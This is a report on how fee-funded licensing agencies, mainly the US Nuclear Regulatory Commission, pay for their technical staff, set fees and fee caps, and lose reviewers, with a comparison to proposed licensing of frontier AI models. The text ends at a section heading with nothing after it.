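# Fee-funded regulators and the technical capacity to license frontier technologies

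## What a licensing agency does and how it is paid

A licence is permission that a person or firm must obtain before starting an activity that the law otherwise forbids. A licensing agency is the public body that grants, refuses, suspends and withdraws licences. In the United States, for example, a company must satisfy federal officials that a nuclear power station is safe before loading fuel, and going ahead without their permission would be illegal even if the plant ran well. To decide applications, an agency needs money and people who understand what it licenses. The firms it regulates usually have more of both than the government does, and an agency that relies on their money and experts may judge them less strictly than it should.

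### Licences, registration, inspection and audit

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools for regulating AI, each with its own practical difficulties. The same distinctions apply to other technologies.

Registration makes a firm or a product known to the state. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registry of AI models that Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers would have to tell the government how much computing power and data went into a model, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass a test or meet a standard. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could take it off the market by suspending its registration. Registration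 would then work rather like a licence that the government grants automatically and can take back.

In an inspection, officials examine a site or a firm's records to see whether the firm follows the rules, usually after the activity has begun. Most licensing agencies inspect the firms they have licensed. An audit is an independent check against a stated standard, and it ends in a report. The auditor may be a private firm and has no power to permit or forbid anything. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent compliance audits of AI developers from 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

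A licensing agency can stop a firm at the start, whereas ordinary enforcement, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out, penalises a firm after it has broken a rule. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attributes the strength of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to this power, since a drug company cannot market a new medicine until the FDA approves it. An understaffed inspectorate makes fewer visits while firms carry on, but because firms need a licence before they can start, an understaffed licensing agency must either keep them waiting or approve applications it has not properly examined.

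### Two existing regimes and a proposed one

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 as an independent federal agency to license and inspect civilian reactors and the users of nuclear materials. An applicant submits a safety case, and the agency's engineers and scientists review it. The firms the NRC regulates pay for most of its budget.

Under US law, only laboratories registered with the Federal Select Agent Program may possess select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Small staffs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) jointly run the programme and inspect the laboratories. Registration is in substance a licence, because officials must approve a laboratory before it may hold a select agent.

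A licence for frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing such a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) collects early statements of support made in the US Senate by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. It also includes a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that would make a licence conditional on risk management and testing before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* preferred to reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

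### Whether the United States licenses AI models

As of the start of December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to obtain a licence before building or releasing an AI model. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Congress could still require testing before release, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

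Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a form of licensing on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the Commerce Secretary told the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the restrictions as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reported that neither side would detail what Anthropic had changed. The letter applied export law to models that customers were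 already using and gave no reason for the restrictions.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from the same month, argues that the executive order had in practice set up an involuntary licensing regime, and cites the withdrawal of Fable and the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. This fairly describes what the companies faced that summer, but it fits the law less well, because developers had no general duty to apply for a license and no published standard to meet. In October, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complained that nobody yet knew which agency was responsible for judging whether AI firms kept their commitments.

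Several bills would change this. The FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises, would require independent audits and incident reports and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need permission to begin. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill and might advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a true licence by requiring companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, but it remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could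 ban powerful AI in the US*. New York has chosen registration, and large frontier developers operating in the state must register with its Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. They must also publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the listed duties do not include getting approval for a release.

### Who pays, who sets the total, and who directs the examiners

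A regulator's independence depends on who pays for it, who sets its total budget, and who chooses and directs its examiners. Arguments about independence often focus on the first, but an arrangement can look safe on one of these points and weak on another.

A service fee is a charge for work done for one applicant or licensee, usually the hours worked times an hourly rate. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, a 10,000-hour review would cost the applicant $3 million. An annual fee is a yearly charge on licence holders that covers costs the agency cannot bill to anyone in particular, such as the cost of writing rules. Many agencies that charge fees cannot spend the money without an appropriation, which is a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum.

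Licensees and applicants pay for most of the NRC's budget, but Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend. The NRC therefore cannot hire more reviewers just because more applicants are willing to pay for reviews. The agency does choose the reviewers and direct their work.

General taxation funds the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress sets the total through the budgets of the CDC and the USDA, which supply and direct the inspectors. The laboratories have no part in setting the budget or directing the inspectors. Tax funding does not guarantee money for a particular task, however. The Congressional Research Service observed that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse the order requires it to form.

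A firm may have far more control over an auditor. A publicly traded company hires the accountants who audit its books and agrees on their fee, although the accountants direct their own staff and must follow professional standards. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 could create a similar arrangement for AI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each large developer and its models. The developers might pay these evaluators' salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a critical account that drew on reporting by Politico. If so, a developer that could choose its evaluator from the register each year would have leverage that it would lack if someone else assigned the evaluator.

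The FDA falls somewhere in between. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that user fees from applicant firms fund 65 percent of the agency's work, and adds that the FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money. The companies therefore have a say in how their fees are spent, but the reviewers remain government employees.

### The case for fees and the case for taxes

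The standard argument for fees is that whoever benefits from a licence should pay for it. A licence holder may sell electricity or medicines that an unlicensed rival may not, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers pay for the review. A fee also adds the cost of supervision to the price of the product, so that the customers of a hazardous industry bear it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposed federal AI regulator that would likewise be funded by charter fees.

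The standard argument for funding a licensing agency from general taxation is that safety is a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A town downwind of a reactor benefits from careful licensing whether or not its residents have paid for it. Each resident would gain by letting the others pay, so voluntary contributions would fall short and the state has to make payment compulsory.

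A safety review gives the applicant a private permission and also protects the neighbours, so the beneficiary argument and the public-good argument each apply to part of its cost. The beneficiary argument supports service fees better than annual fees. In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that the government's general fee statute allowed charges for specific services to identifiable recipients, but not a yearly assessment on a whole industry. An agency needs separate authority from Congress to levy such an assessment. The public-good argument shows that somebody must be made to pay, but an annual fee is also compulsory, and the argument gives no reason to charge the taxpayer rather than the firm that creates the hazard.

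### Technical capacity and capture

Technical capacity means the staff, tools, access and outside help a regulator needs to test an applicant's claims. Money can buy only some of these. Hadfield points out that researchers and regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against published science, whereas companies build the most advanced AI models under trade secrecy and outsiders cannot reproduce them. Without access, even a well-funded agency would have to take the developer's word. Capacity also takes time to build. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that it would take months, if not years, to establish the dedicated agency and clear standards that AI licensing needs.

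Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of a regulator's decisions from the public interest towards that of the regulated industry. In the best-known account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in 2014, requiring that the industry caused the shift by its own intent and action. Dependence on industry money can lead to capture. The AI Now Institute also lists lobbying, the movement of staff between agency and industry, and consultants who work for both. For AI, the institute adds the risk that an agency would have to run its tests on cloud computers belonging to companies whose products it oversees. Funding the agency entirely from taxes would leave these other routes to capture open.

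A lax decision by itself is weak evidence of capture, because other causes can produce the same decision. Suppose an agency approves a model based on the developer's own tests, and the model later proves dangerous. The reviewers may have lacked the skill or the access to find the flaw. They may have found it and let it pass because the agency had grown used to putting the developer's interests first. Or elected officials may have publicly told the agency to accept developers' tests because they wanted faster releases.

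An agency's wider record helps to distinguish incompetence, capture and a policy of leniency. An incompetent agency should make mistakes in both directions, delaying safe applications as well as approving dangerous ones, and better staff and tools should reduce them. A captured agency's mistakes repeatedly favour the industry, even when the agency's own experts object. A policy of leniency leaves a public instruction from a named person, whom voters can punish. Executive Order 14409, signed by the President, is an example. Its opening section presents the refusal of "overly burdensome regulation" as a reason for American success in AI. In an exit poll five months later, which Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

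Open leniency can be hard to tell apart from capture, because lobbying may have shaped what the elected officials chose. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes Congress as heavily lobbied by the large technology companies. That lobbying may well distort policy, but it does so before policy reaches the regulator, so changing how an agency collects its fees would do little about it.

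## How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turns its budget into fees

### From user charges to full cost recovery

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, the general fee statute in the Supreme Court's 1974 ruling, lets the NRC bill a company for reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. Under the act, the NRC can't bill a company for writing a safety rule or studying how radiation weakens steel, because that work isn't done for any single company.

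Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authority to charge for such work in the 1980s, then raised the share of its budget that fees had to cover several times. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC's final rule on fees for the year to 30 September 2026, describes these changes. A 1985 act required the NRC to recover 33 percent of its budget, and the agency began charging annual fees for this purpose in fiscal 1987. For 1988 and 1989 the target was at least 45 percent. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 raised it to approximately 100 percent, less certain excluded amounts, for 1991 through 1995. From 2001 Congress lowered the target by two percentage points a year until it reached 90 percent in 2005.

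The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA) restored the higher figure, requiring the NRC to recover approximately 100 percent of its budget "to the maximum extent practicable", apart from a list of excluded activities. The NRC must collect service fees first, then recover the rest through annual fees, which it must divide fairly among licence holders. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to speed the deployment of new reactors, lengthened the list of exclusions and cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors. Its fee provisions took effect in October 2025.

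### Congress still sets the total

By default, federal law requires agencies to send their receipts to the Treasury. The NRC's yearly appropriation lets the agency keep its fees instead, within a total that Congress has approved.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* contains the agency's proposed wording for its appropriation. Congress would appropriate $952.7 million for salaries and expenses. The NRC would keep an estimated $804.5 million in fees, and the appropriation would shrink by the amount of fees received, leaving taxpayers to provide about $148.2 million. A similar clause covered the agency's inspector general. Including that office, the NRC asked for $971.5 million, with $819.4 million to come from fees and $152.1 million from taxes. Congress enacted the same total in January 2026.

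If reviewers bill $10 million more than the NRC had forecast, the taxpayers' share falls by $10 million and the agency has no more to spend than before. Since fiscal 2016, Congress has also required the NRC to give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before changing a programme's funding by more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, and the proposed wording repeats that requirement. When several commenters on the 2026 fees asked the NRC to use unspent funds from earlier years to reduce the fees, it replied that it could do so only if Congress directed it to and cut the new appropriation to match.

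This arrangement removes one motive for overcharging, since a longer review does not enlarge the agency's budget. It may also make Congress less careful about that budget, because another million dollars for work that licensees pay for adds almost nothing to the deficit. Licensees have the strongest reason to complain about the size of the budget, and some commenters on the 2026 fees did complain about it.

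### What "100 percent" leaves out

The final rule divides the budget as follows, in millions of dollars.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 944.1 | 971.5 |
| Excluded activities | 137.1 | 152.6 |
| Fees to collect, after billing adjustments | 808.8 | 818.8 |
| Service fees | 205.4 | 188.2 |
| Annual fees | 603.4 | 630.6 |

Because some costs are excluded, "100 percent" recovery comes to about 84 percent of the NRC's whole budget in 2026, and general taxation pays for the rest. NEIMA names some of the exclusions and lets the Commission, the body of up to five members that heads the NRC, add others, which the agency calls fee relief.

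Some of the excluded work has no NRC licensee to bill. Many states, called Agreement States, have taken over licensing radioactive materials within their borders. The NRC spends $10.7 million overseeing these states and $14.2 million supporting them, but their hospitals and factories hold state licences. Another $14.4 million goes to general homeland security, and $1.6 million pays for inspector general services for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate agency.

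Other exclusions are subsidies. Exempting non-profit educational institutions costs $13.7 million, and lower fees for small businesses cost $10.4 million. The Commission also uses fee relief where too few licensees remain to fund a programme. Only two of the 29 operating research reactors and similar facilities pay annual fees, and the Commission excluded $7.5 million of the costs of the programme covering these facilities. Splitting that sum between the two could have added about $3.75 million to each facility's annual fee, which is now $98,200.

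Three further exclusions support the nuclear industry's expansion. Taxpayers provide $20.6 million for work on nuclear exports and international innovation, $19.2 million for preparing regulations for advanced reactors, and $19.4 million for overhead that the NRC may no longer charge to advanced-reactor developers. Most of the remaining taxpayer money goes to decommissioning and uranium recovery.

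### The price of an hour

The NRC calculates most service fees using an hourly rate for its reviewers' time. To set the rate, it starts with the pay of its "mission-direct" staff, who review, inspect and do research. It adds the cost of their supervisors, assistants and travel, and then agency-wide costs such as rent, computing and the inspector general. It divides the total by the hours that mission-direct staff will spend on mission work. The NRC generally bills separately for contractors who help with a particular application.

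The government counts 2,087 paid hours in a working year, but leave, holidays, training and administration take up some of them. The NRC examined its time records for fiscal 2022 to 2024, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* show, and found that about 71 percent of recorded hours went to mission work. That gives 1,481 productive hours a year for each full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning the work of one full-time employee for a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then calculated the 2026 rate:

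$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 FTE × 1,481 hours) = $337 an hour

The hourly rate rose 5.9 percent from $318 in 2025, even though the costs it covers fell 3.3 percent from $815.8 million. It rose because available staff hours fell faster, by 8.7 percent, from 2,566,873 to 2,343,090. The NRC had lost staff, mainly through a government-wide resignation programme, and the remaining staff had slightly fewer productive hours each. The ADVANCE Act also reduced the total by moving international work to the excluded list, which removed the staff who do it from the calculation.

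Overhead accounts for most of the rise. Of the $337 hourly rate, about $154 pays for mission-direct staff, $49 for their supervisors and other support, and $133 for agency-wide costs. Agency-wide costs fell slightly, from $313.8 million to $312.3 million, but spreading them over fewer hours accounted for about $11 of the $19 increase. When a commenter asked the NRC to check the figure because staff numbers had fallen, the agency replied that it still had to maintain its buildings, computer systems, security and personnel services. A regulator with high fixed costs therefore tends to charge more per hour when it has fewer staff.

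### A cheaper hour for advanced reactors

Developers of advanced reactors, which are broadly designs that improve substantially on existing plants, pay less than half the ordinary rate. The ADVANCE Act bases their rate on the pay of mission-direct staff in the reactor safety programme and leaves out overhead:

$282.8 million ÷ (1,236.6 FTE × 1,481 hours) = $154 an hour

The discount covers the review of an application and, until 30 September 2030, certain work before the developer applies. It does not cover later licence amendments and renewals.

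Taxpayers pay the other $183. One commenter asked whether existing licensees would pay it through their annual fees and urged the NRC to prevent this. The agency replied that the ADVANCE Act includes the overhead it may not charge these developers among the excluded activities. This overhead is the $19.4 million in the list of exclusions. In its budget request, the NRC described such costs as "previously borne by the licensee".

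### The annual fee is the remainder

The NRC bases annual fees on its budget, not on the value of a year's supervision of a reactor. It takes the budget for a class of licensees, subtracts the service fees it expects from that class, adds a few shared costs, and divides the result across the class. The NRC gives these figures for operating power reactors, in millions of dollars except for the number of reactors. They may not sum exactly because of rounding.

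| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the class | 668.9 | 682.4 |
| Less expected service fees | 174.1 | 158.6 |
| Plus shared costs and billing adjustments | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Annual fees to collect | 500.0 | 527.6 |
| Number of reactors | 94 | 95 |
| Annual fee per reactor | 5.319 | 5.554 |

The class's budget rose by $13.5 million while its expected service fees fell by $15.5 million, and the annual fee had to cover both changes. The NRC attributes the higher budget partly to construction work for an office relocation, computer systems and contract research. It says expected service fees fell mainly because its staff had found quicker ways to review licence renewals and had finished reviewing a small reactor design from NuScale, and because a government shutdown had reduced billable work.

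The quicker renewals directly benefit the companies applying for them, which pay for fewer hours. But unless the agency's budget falls by as much, the cost of the hours saved moves into the annual fee, and every operator pays a share. The industry as a whole saves money only if the budget falls.

The fee also depends on the fee base, the set of firms over which the agency spreads its charges. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the operating class after a period in decommissioning, bringing the number of reactors to 95. Without it, the same $527.6 million would have come to about $5.613 million for each of the other 94, so its return lowered their fees by about $59,000 each. The fee base for users of radioactive materials shrank when Connecticut became an Agreement State. The number of NRC licensees in that class fell from about 2,300 to 2,200, which helped raise the annual fee in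 every category.

Operating reactors provide about 84 percent of the annual fees the NRC collects. Each reactor's annual fee is $5.879 million, which includes $325,000 for regulating spent fuel storage and decommissioning.

### The ceiling, and paying for a future competitor

NEIMA caps the annual fee for an operating reactor, to the maximum extent practicable, at the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, which is $6.537 million for 2026. The actual fee is $983,000 below the cap, a difference of about $93 million across 95 reactors. Because annual fees cover what service fees do not, service-fee income from operating reactors could fall by more than half before the annual fee reached the cap, if the budget and the number of reactors stayed the same.

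A long slump in applications or a run of plant closures could still put the ceiling in conflict with the duty to recover the full budget, though both requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable." Congress would then presumably have to cut the budget or let taxpayers cover more of it.

The method also creates a conflict of interest between existing and future operators. A regulator has to recruit and train reviewers before it receives an application, but it cannot bill anyone for a review until the application arrives. Unless Congress excludes the cost of having these reviewers ready, the annual fee covers it. Companies that sell electricity pay most of that fee, so they may be helping to fund reviewers who later license a competing plant.

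In its 2026 request, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sought $88.6 million and 315 full-time-equivalent staff for work on new reactors, before agency-wide overhead. That was 21 more staff than the year before, while the number for operating reactors fell by 126. Applicants' service fees cover part of the cost of new-reactor work, but operators of existing plants may have to cover any shortfall through their annual fees. For instance, the end of NuScale's review contributed to a drop in service fees, which raised those operators' annual fees. No small modular reactor is operating yet, so none pays an annual fee.

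Applications can also arrive late. The NRC increased its 2026 transport budget largely to review packages for moving microreactors, including Radiant Industries' Kaleidos, but Radiant's expected submission date moved to late in the fiscal year. The NRC lists that delay among the reasons for lower service fees in the transport class. It recovers general transport costs from other licensees, including reactor operators and users of radioactive materials, so an industrial radiographer may pay a little towards the agency's readiness to review microreactor packages.

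Congress has taken some of this burden off existing licensees. Taxpayers cover the $19.2 million for preparing advanced-reactor regulations and the $19.4 million of overhead that the reduced rate leaves out. Established operators may also gain if a new plant opens, because it will share the fees, and some of them will want to build new reactors themselves. But they pay now, and the projects that would bring these benefits may never be finished.

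### Fixed caps on service fees

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which called for fixed deadlines on licensing decisions and for caps on service fees to enforce them. The NRC adopted the caps first, effective 1 October 2026, and left the deadlines to a later rule. In March, in the proposed version of its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency wrote that the order required the caps, but by June it wrote that the order "announces a policy". On either reading, the President started a change to the fees of an agency that Congress had set up to be independent.

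The caps cover requests that end in a final safety evaluation, which is the NRC's written assessment of whether a proposal meets its safety requirements. These include requests for a new reactor design, a construction permit or a change to an existing licence. A cap applies from when the NRC accepts a complete application for review until the final decision. It does not cover consultations before an application or the initial check that the application is complete. Commenters asked the NRC to include that check, but the agency replied that it could not judge how much work an application needed until it had a complete one.

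A combined license lets a company build and operate a reactor. For an application that relies on no earlier approvals, the fee cap is $30.145 million at the ordinary rate and $14.590 million for an advanced reactor. The NRC calculates each cap by multiplying its estimate of staff hours by the relevant hourly rate and adding contractors' costs. Together, the two caps imply an estimate of 85,000 staff hours and $1.5 million for contractors. Those hours equal a year's work for about 57 people, at 1,481 hours each.

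These amounts are upper limits for a whole category. For each application, the NRC must set a lower, tailored cap if it can. It expects to do so, for instance, for a simpler reactor or for a developer that has consulted it thoroughly before applying.

The agency may raise a cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that will lead to substantial delay or significantly more work. An applicant's request to pause the review would count, for example, but a government shutdown normally would not. After a failure, the NRC sets a new cap at the lowest practicable amount. An applicant that disputes a cap must take the dispute to the NRC's chief financial officer.

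If the review of an ordinary combined license took 95,000 hours instead of 85,000, the extra work would cost $3.37 million at $337 an hour. If the applicant's failure caused the overrun, the applicant would pay for it under a higher cap. Otherwise, the NRC would keep working but could not charge the excess to the applicant or to other licensees through their annual fees.

The NRC does not expect this to happen. It argues that if this did happen, NEIMA would allow the agency not to recover the sum through fees, because the act requires full recovery only as far as practicable and lets the Commission designate fee relief. By that reasoning, taxpayers would cover the sum. But Congress fixes the agency's total budget in advance, so unless the appropriation had left room for the overrun, the NRC would probably have to take the money from other work.

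### Will the caps make reviews more efficient?

The NRC argues that the caps make costs predictable and push its own staff to be efficient. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) quotes the agency's announcement that applicants "will know in advance the maximum fees they could face". This is a substantial benefit for a start-up that has to raise money before it has anything to sell, although it learns its exact cap only after the NRC has accepted its application.

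The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced nuclear energy, generally favours fee reform and shares the NRC's aim of greater efficiency. But in *NIA Public Comments*, it disagreed that the proposed caps would serve that aim, raised legal and policy concerns, and asked the agency to leave the caps out of the final rule.

The NRC's analysis of the comments describes the critics' concerns in more detail but does not name the critics. They feared that staff might be reluctant to take on work that could exceed a cap and might engage less with applicants. They also feared that applicants might respond slowly to the NRC's questions. An applicant pays nothing for further staff hours once its bill has reached the cap, so it has less financial reason to respond quickly.

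The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected these objections. It predicted that staff would look for the most important safety issues early and control their projects more tightly, and that applicants would cooperate to avoid a finding of applicant failure. It also said the benefits would outweigh any harm, and it did not change the caps in response.

The NRC's answer about slow applicants is fairly convincing, because a developer that causes a long delay risks a higher cap. Its answer about its own staff is weaker. Better project management may prevent some overruns, but it does not pay for the extra hours when a difficult safety question takes longer than estimated. The estimates are also partly forecasts, because the NRC started with the cost of past reviews, removed outliers, and allowed for efficiencies that it expects but has not yet achieved. Some commenters, though, thought particular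 caps were too high to impose any discipline. The caps are too new for experience to settle the question.

The legal objection also has some basis in the statute. NEIMA requires the NRC to collect fees from whoever receives a service "to cover the costs" of providing it, and a fee cap below those costs leaves part of them uncovered. The agency's defence depends heavily on the words "to the maximum extent practicable". Those words plainly allow for debts it cannot collect, but it is less clear whether they also cover charges it has decided not to make.

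The caps may also bring the NRC more work. The agency thinks they might lead existing licensees to submit more requests and draw new applicants into the market, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a procedural review by the audit office of Congress.

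## Staffing a regulator when licence applications come in waves

If the fee caps attract more applicants, the NRC will need more reviewers, and it cannot train them as fast as companies can file applications. Applications come in waves because developers respond to the same events, such as a new subsidy or a jump in electricity demand. Developers also tend to give up at about the same time, so an agency that hires for a wave may still be training its recruits when the applications stop.

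Other federal nuclear work gives some idea of how long training can take. At Hanford, a former plutonium factory in Washington state, the Energy Department's directors of large clean-up projects can need up to ten years to qualify fully, according to a GAO report quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20*. Officials there said that someone with two to five years' experience could still count as a new hire. Reviewing a reactor application is a different job, and an engineer who already knows reactor fuel well may be useful much sooner. But a wave of applications can pass within a year or two, before most recruits have learned the whole job.

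### The nuclear renaissance of the 2000s

In the mid-2000s, US electricity companies began planning their first new reactors in decades, encouraged by high gas prices and by loan guarantees and tax credits that Congress approved in 2005. GAO reported in 2007 that the NRC was preparing for at least 20 applications covering 29 reactors. The agency grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010, according to a commentary on the libertarian website Freedom Bunker that defends the NRC's more recent staff losses.

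Most of the projects fell through because a recession slowed the growth in electricity demand and shale gas made gas-fired power cheap. Developers withdrew or suspended applications, and some never used the licences they obtained. The NRC took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the only ones from that wave that have been completed.

By October 2022 the agency had shrunk to 2,640 employees, about a third fewer than in 2010, after what its inspector general called many years of limited hiring due to budget restrictions. Existing operators had a reason to welcome the cuts, because their annual fees paid for reviewers whose time could not be billed to an applicant.

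Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told House lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency had hired many people for the last nuclear renaissance and would change how it made decisions this time. The Freedom Bunker commentary suggests that keeping more staff would not have made the NRC ready for another wave. The Vogtle review shows that a regulator with a large staff can still be slow. But Westinghouse was revising its reactor design while the NRC reviewed the application, so some of the delay had nothing to do with staffing, and a smaller agency might have taken even longer.

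The years of limited hiring probably also left the NRC with too few mid-career staff. By 2024 a third of its staff were eligible to retire, double the government-wide share according to FEDweek. The agency was therefore likely to lose many of its most experienced reviewers just as developers of advanced reactors began to apply for licences.

### Rebuilding the staff, then losing it

In fiscal 2023 the NRC set out to hire 400 people, partly to prepare for those applications. It hired 281 from outside while 199 left, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024). That brought the staff to 2,722. The budget already allowed for about 2,880 full-time equivalents, so higher fees would not have solved the shortfall.

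Slow hiring was part of the problem. The NRC took an average of 148 days to fill a post, from identifying the need to the recruit's first day at work. The average for the rest of the government was 101 days and the official target was 80. Of 24 mid-sized agencies, only one was slower. In an audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General blamed a cumbersome process and too few staff supporting the agency's personnel specialists. It also found that the NRC's hiring report gave no hiring time for nearly 35 percent of outside recruits, and that half of the 161 entries for candidates who had turned down an offer lacked a useful explanation. The office lists all five of the audit's recommendations as still open.

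The staff kept growing until the middle of 2024, then fell sharply. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. According to GAO figures reported by Freedom Bunker, headcount fell 16 percent, from 2,957 to 2,477, and the yearly attrition rate rose from 7.6 percent in fiscal 2024 to 12.4 percent in fiscal 2025.

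The commentary adds that the NRC let only four people go, and argues that this disproves talk of a purge. Dismissals were indeed few, but a government-wide resignation programme was running at the time, and a federal hiring freeze kept the NRC from replacing many of those who left. Executive Order 14300 also required the agency to cut staff as it reorganised, but allowed some functions, including new reactor licensing, to grow. Although licensees paid for most of the NRC's work, the President had a large say in whether it could fill its vacancies.

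NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in the past 16 months and added 59, as Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports. These figures appear to conflict with GAO's, but the two counts cover different periods.

| | Period | Left | Hired | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
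| GAO, as given by Freedom Bunker | July 2024 to June 2026 | about 740 | 270 | about 470 |
| Crowell | mid-January 2025 to mid-May 2026 | 510 | 59 | 451 |
| Difference | the other eight months | about 230 | 211 | about 19 |

Nearly all of the net loss came in Crowell's 16 months, which began at about the same time as the hiring freeze. Most of the hiring happened outside that period, in the second half of 2024 or after mid-May 2026. GAO's figures for departures and hires imply a net loss of 470, while its staff totals show a loss of 480, probably because of rounding.

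The yearly rates also cover different periods. The 12.4 percent rate is for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026) cites a GAO figure of about 17 percent for calendar 2025, which includes departures in the last three months of that year.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting date. July 2024 came at the end of a hiring drive, and in June 2026 the agency had 2,477 employees, only about 6 percent fewer than in October 2022.

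### Which people left

The 16 percent fall in staff probably understates the loss of expertise. Employees on probation, who are mostly recent recruits, left the NRC at a lower rate than its staff as a whole, about 11 percent against about 17 percent, Federal News Network reports. Across the agencies that GAO studied, they left at a higher rate than the workforce as a whole in 2025. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Crowell told the Senate committee the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them.

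Nobody has published a good account of which skills are missing. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the NRC was struggling to hire and keep the people it needed to license advanced reactors. The agency offered bonuses for hard-to-fill posts but had no benchmarks for judging whether the bonuses worked. It later told GAO it would have suitable measures by September 2026.

It missed that date. In its report that month, GAO found that the NRC had still not set measures for its newest hiring powers. The agency also still needed to inventory its workforce and project its critical needs. It planned to do this with a tool that it had postponed several times and now expected to finish by the end of December. The tool appears to be NEXUS, a forecasting application that, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, grew out of a review the NRC began in October 2022. The agency has therefore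 lost hundreds of people without fully knowing what expertise it was losing.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) had listed recruiting and keeping skilled staff among the agency's nine main challenges even before the losses of 2025. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) named the licensing of advanced reactors as one of three areas that needed prompt attention. The NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations GAO had identified a year earlier, though some concerned other matters, such as the security of radioactive sources.

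### Can a smaller staff keep up?

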